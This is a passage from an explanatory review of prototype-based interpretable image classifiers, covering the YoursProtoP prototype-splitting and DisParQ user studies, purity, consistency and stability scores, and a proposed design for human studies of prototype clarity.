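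YoursProtoP then copies the prototype and trains the original and the copy on different groups, with the rest of the network frozen. For a patch that should belong to one of them, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns the patch to that prototype. A third set contains patches from other prototypes, which neither version should claim. For these, the loss applies the following penalty to both versions:

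$$\max\big(0,\,-\log(1-p)-0.1\big)$$

The penalty disappears once $p$ falls below about 0.095. Without the penalty, the two versions could expand and take over patches that belong elsewhere. The last step retrains only the two versions' final-layer weights.

The user study had 54 participants, 18 each for the CUB, Stanford Cars and Oxford-IIIT Pet datasets. Each participant saw the ten prototypes with the most dissimilar groups and decided whether each one was inconsistent. If so, they labelled its patches "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else". YoursProtoP split the prototype using these labels, and the participant said whether the new prototypes were more consistent.

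| | CUB | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged inconsistent before the split | 91.7 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| Judged more consistent after it | 88.3 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| Agreement between users on the labels | 89 | 87 | 50 |
| Agreement between users and the automatic groups | 92 | 78 | 54 |

The first row supports the automatic search on birds and cars, where people usually saw the inconsistencies it had found. These results are weak evidence of how common inconsistent prototypes are in PIP-Net, because the researchers chose the ten most extreme candidates. Agreement was low on pets, which Michalski and colleagues suggest may be because those prototypes contained more than two concepts.

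The evidence for the repair itself is weaker. Participants judged whether the result was better just after declaring a prototype inconsistent and spending time labelling its patches, so some may have said yes because they expected an improvement. A control condition could show them a random split of the same patches, without revealing which prototypes the method had retrained.

Splitting also takes time. On CUB, participants needed about six minutes for ten prototypes, so going through the 495 prototypes of a typical PIP-Net at that rate would take around five hours. Repeated splitting may also reduce accuracy. It stayed at 84.3 percent on CUB after ten splits, but fell with more splits on FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of birds assembled from 26 parts.

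### DisParQ: one prototype for each location

YoursProtoP repairs prototypes that already mix several features. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent the mixing by separating what a part is from how it looks. For example, a wheel prototype should respond to all wheels, while a separate code records the type of wheel.

DisParQ works on top of a frozen encoder, usually DINOv2, and learns without class labels. Its 1,024 prototypes compete for each location in the image through a softmax over their negative squared distances. It keeps the 16 with the highest average response and assigns every location to exactly one of them.

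For each selected prototype, DisParQ averages the vectors in its region and rescales the average and the prototype to length 1. It then subtracts one from the other to represent how this example differs from the prototype. Finally, it replaces this difference with the closest entries from a learned list, which gives a compact code called an attribute.

A decoder receives only the prototypes' identities, locations and attributes, and has to reproduce the vector that DINOv2 computed for the whole image. A simple classifier trained on the decoder's output scored 83.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 83.4 percent for DINOv2 itself. On PartImageNet, removing the attributes from a similar version of the network lowered the score by about 12 percentage points. A viewer who knows only that the image contains a wheel therefore lacks information that the classifier uses.

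### Rating a prototype and finding it in a new image

Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ's prototypes with those of PIP-Net and CFM, a method that learns visual concepts and names them with words from a text vocabulary. They recruited 120 native English speakers, who answered 42 questions about CUB, Stanford Cars and PartImageNet without knowing which method had produced each prototype.

Half of the questions showed the best-matching patches for one prototype and asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistently the patches showed the same visual feature. The other half also showed a new image with four marked regions. Participants chose the region they thought belonged to the prototype, or "None of the above", and the correct answer was the region where the network had located the prototype. Pardyl and colleagues took the idea for the second task from HIVE. The table shows the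 percentage of correct answers.

| Method | All images | CUB | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |

Guessing among the four regions would be right 25 percent of the time, so people could use the prototypes of all three methods to some extent. Overall, DisParQ did better than both other methods by a statistically significant margin, but on CUB it was not significantly better than PIP-Net.

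Participants rated DisParQ's prototypes as more consistent overall, with the largest gap on CUB. On PartImageNet, they rated all three methods similarly low, even though DisParQ had its largest advantage over PIP-Net in the matching task on that dataset. People can evidently use a prototype that they don't consider very consistent, and a high rating doesn't guarantee that they can find the same part in a new image.

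Part of the difference in matching may come from the regions rather than the prototypes. DisParQ assigns each location to one prototype, so its regions can't overlap. PIP-Net and CFM can mark overlapping or spread-out regions, which would make the right answer harder to pick even when the prototype is clear. A fairer test would use regions of similar size and spacing for every method.

The small number of prototypes is a bigger limitation. Each version of the survey had seven prototypes per method for each task, or 21 across the three versions. With 120 participants, the study measures the difficulty of those 21 prototypes fairly precisely, but the difficulty of a method's whole set of prototypes much less precisely. The statistical tests compared participants' scores without allowing for variation between prototypes.

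### Purity, consistency and stability

Automatic scores avoid the cost of recruiting people, but most depend on labelled body parts. Purity, for example, is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same part.

Michalski and colleagues use a stricter version of purity, called pattern purity, on FunnyBirds. It is $1/k$ for a prototype whose patches show $k$ different combinations of parts. If nine patches contain only a bill and one contains only a wing, ordinary purity is 0.9, but pattern purity is 0.5 because there are two combinations. Ordinary purity measures how dominant the main part is, whereas a single odd patch lowers pattern purity as much as an even split between bills and wings would.

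Consistency, as Huang and colleagues define it, measures whether a prototype lands on the same object part in different images. Suppose a network has two prototypes. One lands on a bird's bill in nine of ten photographs, and the other lands on the bill in six and the wing in four. If a prototype must land on the same part in at least 80 percent of images to count as consistent, only the first qualifies, and the network's consistency is 50 percent.

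Stability, from the same researchers, measures whether a prototype still matches the same part after a small disturbance such as noise. A consistent prototype can still be unstable. It might match the bill in every clean photograph but the stomach when noise is added, as happened in the attacks by Hoffmann and colleagues.

These names don't always refer to the same calculation. Pardyl and colleagues take their consistency score from the CFM paper and compute it with outlines of object parts. Among the label-free methods they tested, DisParQ scores highest, at 16.3 percent. This score and purity aren't on comparable scales, so 16.3 percent isn't necessarily worse than a purity of 0.9.

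Even purity varies with the set-up, so researchers can't rank networks by comparing purity scores from separate papers. PIP-Net scored 0.92 with a ConvNeXt encoder in the original paper, but 0.47 with a frozen DINOv2 encoder in the DisParQ experiments, which also used a different procedure to select prototypes.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* addresses this problem with an open-source library, QuanProto, that computes 22 scores, 13 of them new. It applies them to three models chosen for their different designs: ProtoPNet, where each prototype belongs to one class; ProtoPool, where classes share prototypes stored as vectors; and PIP-Net, where classes share prototypes without stored vectors. Besides images of birds and cars, the paper uses animal photographs divided so that the training and test images have different backgrounds. The change in background can reveal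 prototypes that look pure on familiar images because the animal and its surroundings always appear together.

Purity also varies between prototypes in the same network. On CUB, Michalski and colleagues list average purities of 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.63 for PIP-Net, both with ResNet50 encoders, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.25. If the standard deviations describe the spread between prototypes, as seems likely, many ProtoPNet prototypes are purer than PIP-Net's average, and a network's average is a poor guide to the few prototypes in a particular explanation.

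### Where the scores and people disagree

The ten CUB prototypes in the YoursProtoP study had an average purity of 0.84 before splitting, yet participants called them inconsistent in about 165 of 180 judgements. Both results can be right, because people notice differences in colour, which purity doesn't measure. A prototype that shows the throats of some birds and the differently coloured heads of others may have high purity if one labelled part appears in most of the patches.

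Splitting raised the purity to 0.90. Michalski and colleagues present this as better than other networks, but their table compares ten selected prototypes with whole-network averages. The complete PIP-Net with the same encoder has a purity of 0.92, so the ten prototypes started below average and ended close to it. The participants' answers suggest a much larger improvement than the six-point rise in purity, though the leading question may have exaggerated it.

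The gap is in the other direction in the DisParQ experiments, where DisParQ's purity on CUB was 54.5 percent, compared with 37.3 percent for PIP-Net before training with labels and 47.0 percent afterwards. Yet people matched the two methods' prototypes about equally well. Both methods' prototypes may already have been pure enough for people to do this task, or seven prototypes per method may be too few to reveal a difference.

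Scores based on labelled parts can also mislead. PartImageNet treats an animal's head as one part. When a head fills the frame, DisParQ may divide it into snout, eyes, ears and fur. A person could name each of these, but DisParQ may lose points for splitting one part into several. Pardyl and colleagues found that most of the images where DisParQ did worst relative to other methods were of this kind.

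Conversely, coarse prototypes can score higher on purity. PDiscoFormer, a network that divides objects into a fixed number of parts, had a purity of 64.3 percent on CUB with four or eight parts and 40.4 percent with sixteen. Someone choosing by purity alone would pick the versions with fewer parts, even if the finer divisions helped people understand a prediction.

Part-based scores are also of little use for comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10. Neither dataset has labelled parts, and a whole-image prototype of a 4 has no obvious part comparable to a bird's bill or a car's wheel. Comparing clarity across these datasets therefore depends on people's judgments.

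### Naming, matching and predicting

A study of clarity should test separately whether people can name a prototype, match it to an input, and predict what the classifier will do, because a single rating combines these abilities. The same design can work for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the controls for encoder, decoder and format already in place.

The researcher should draw many prototypes at random. Suppose accuracy on the matching task varies between prototypes with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With seven prototypes per dataset, the average has a standard error of 9.4 points, however many people take part. With 60 prototypes, it falls to 3.2 points. The analysis should treat both participants and prototypes as samples from larger groups.

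Different people should do each task, because seeing a prototype beside its matching input reveals what the prototype shows. Every task should include a few questions with known answers to identify careless participants, as in the study by Carlini and colleagues.

**Naming.** Participants see a prototype without its class and write down what the picture shows, then which feature they think it stands for. Keeping the two answers apart matters on MNIST, where people may all name the digit but disagree about the feature. The class label provides a correct answer to the first question. The second has no such answer, so the researcher can measure how often two people give the same one. If 12 of 20 people write "wheel", 5 write "headlight" and 3 write "door", the chance that two of them agree is

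$$\frac{12\cdot 11+5\cdot 4+3\cdot 2}{20\cdot 19}\approx 0.42$$

In this task, all prototypes can score high or all can score low, unlike in the task of choosing the worst of nine images. The scores can therefore show whether one dataset's prototypes are clearer than another's.

In the matching task, participants see an input and four prototypes, and choose the prototype to which the network gives the highest similarity score. All four prototypes should come from the same class. If the choices were a ship, a dog, a frog and a truck, anyone who recognised a ship in the input could answer correctly without understanding the latent space. The three wrong choices should also have clearly lower scores than the right one, since people can't be expected to separate prototypes with nearly equal scores.

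For part prototypes, participants can choose between regions of the input, as in the DisParQ study. Borycki and colleagues instead asked people to rate the visual similarity between prototype and input from 1 to 5. Such ratings have no correct answer, and people may give high scores to pictures that merely look plausible.

In a prediction task, participants see the input with its most similar prototypes, their similarity scores and their weights, and say which label the classifier gave. But people can often answer by labelling the image themselves. On MNIST, where a good network is right on 99.4 percent of test images, someone who ignored the explanation and read the digit would score about 99 percent.

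The researcher should therefore select equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. A person who always gives the true label will then score 50 percent, and anything above that requires information about the classifier. A second group should see the input without the prototypes, because some wrong predictions are easy to guess from the image alone, such as when a 4 looks like a 9. The difference between the two groups' scores is the benefit of the explanation.

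In a harder version, participants predict how changing the input would affect the label. For example, they might say whether a car would keep its label if its wheels were covered, and the researcher could then cover them and run the classifier. This tests whether people understand which feature the prototype represents, including when the picture is clear but the network relies on something else.

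Results from the three tasks would suggest different repairs. If people can't name CIFAR-10 prototypes but can match them to inputs, the display may preserve a useful pattern such as colour while losing the object. If they can name the prototypes but not match them, the network's measure of similarity probably differs from theirs, and a sharper decoder won't help. García-Cuesta and colleagues found a clean 0 that counted as evidence against class 0. Participants could probably name it and match it to inputs, but they couldn't predict its effect without seeing its weights.
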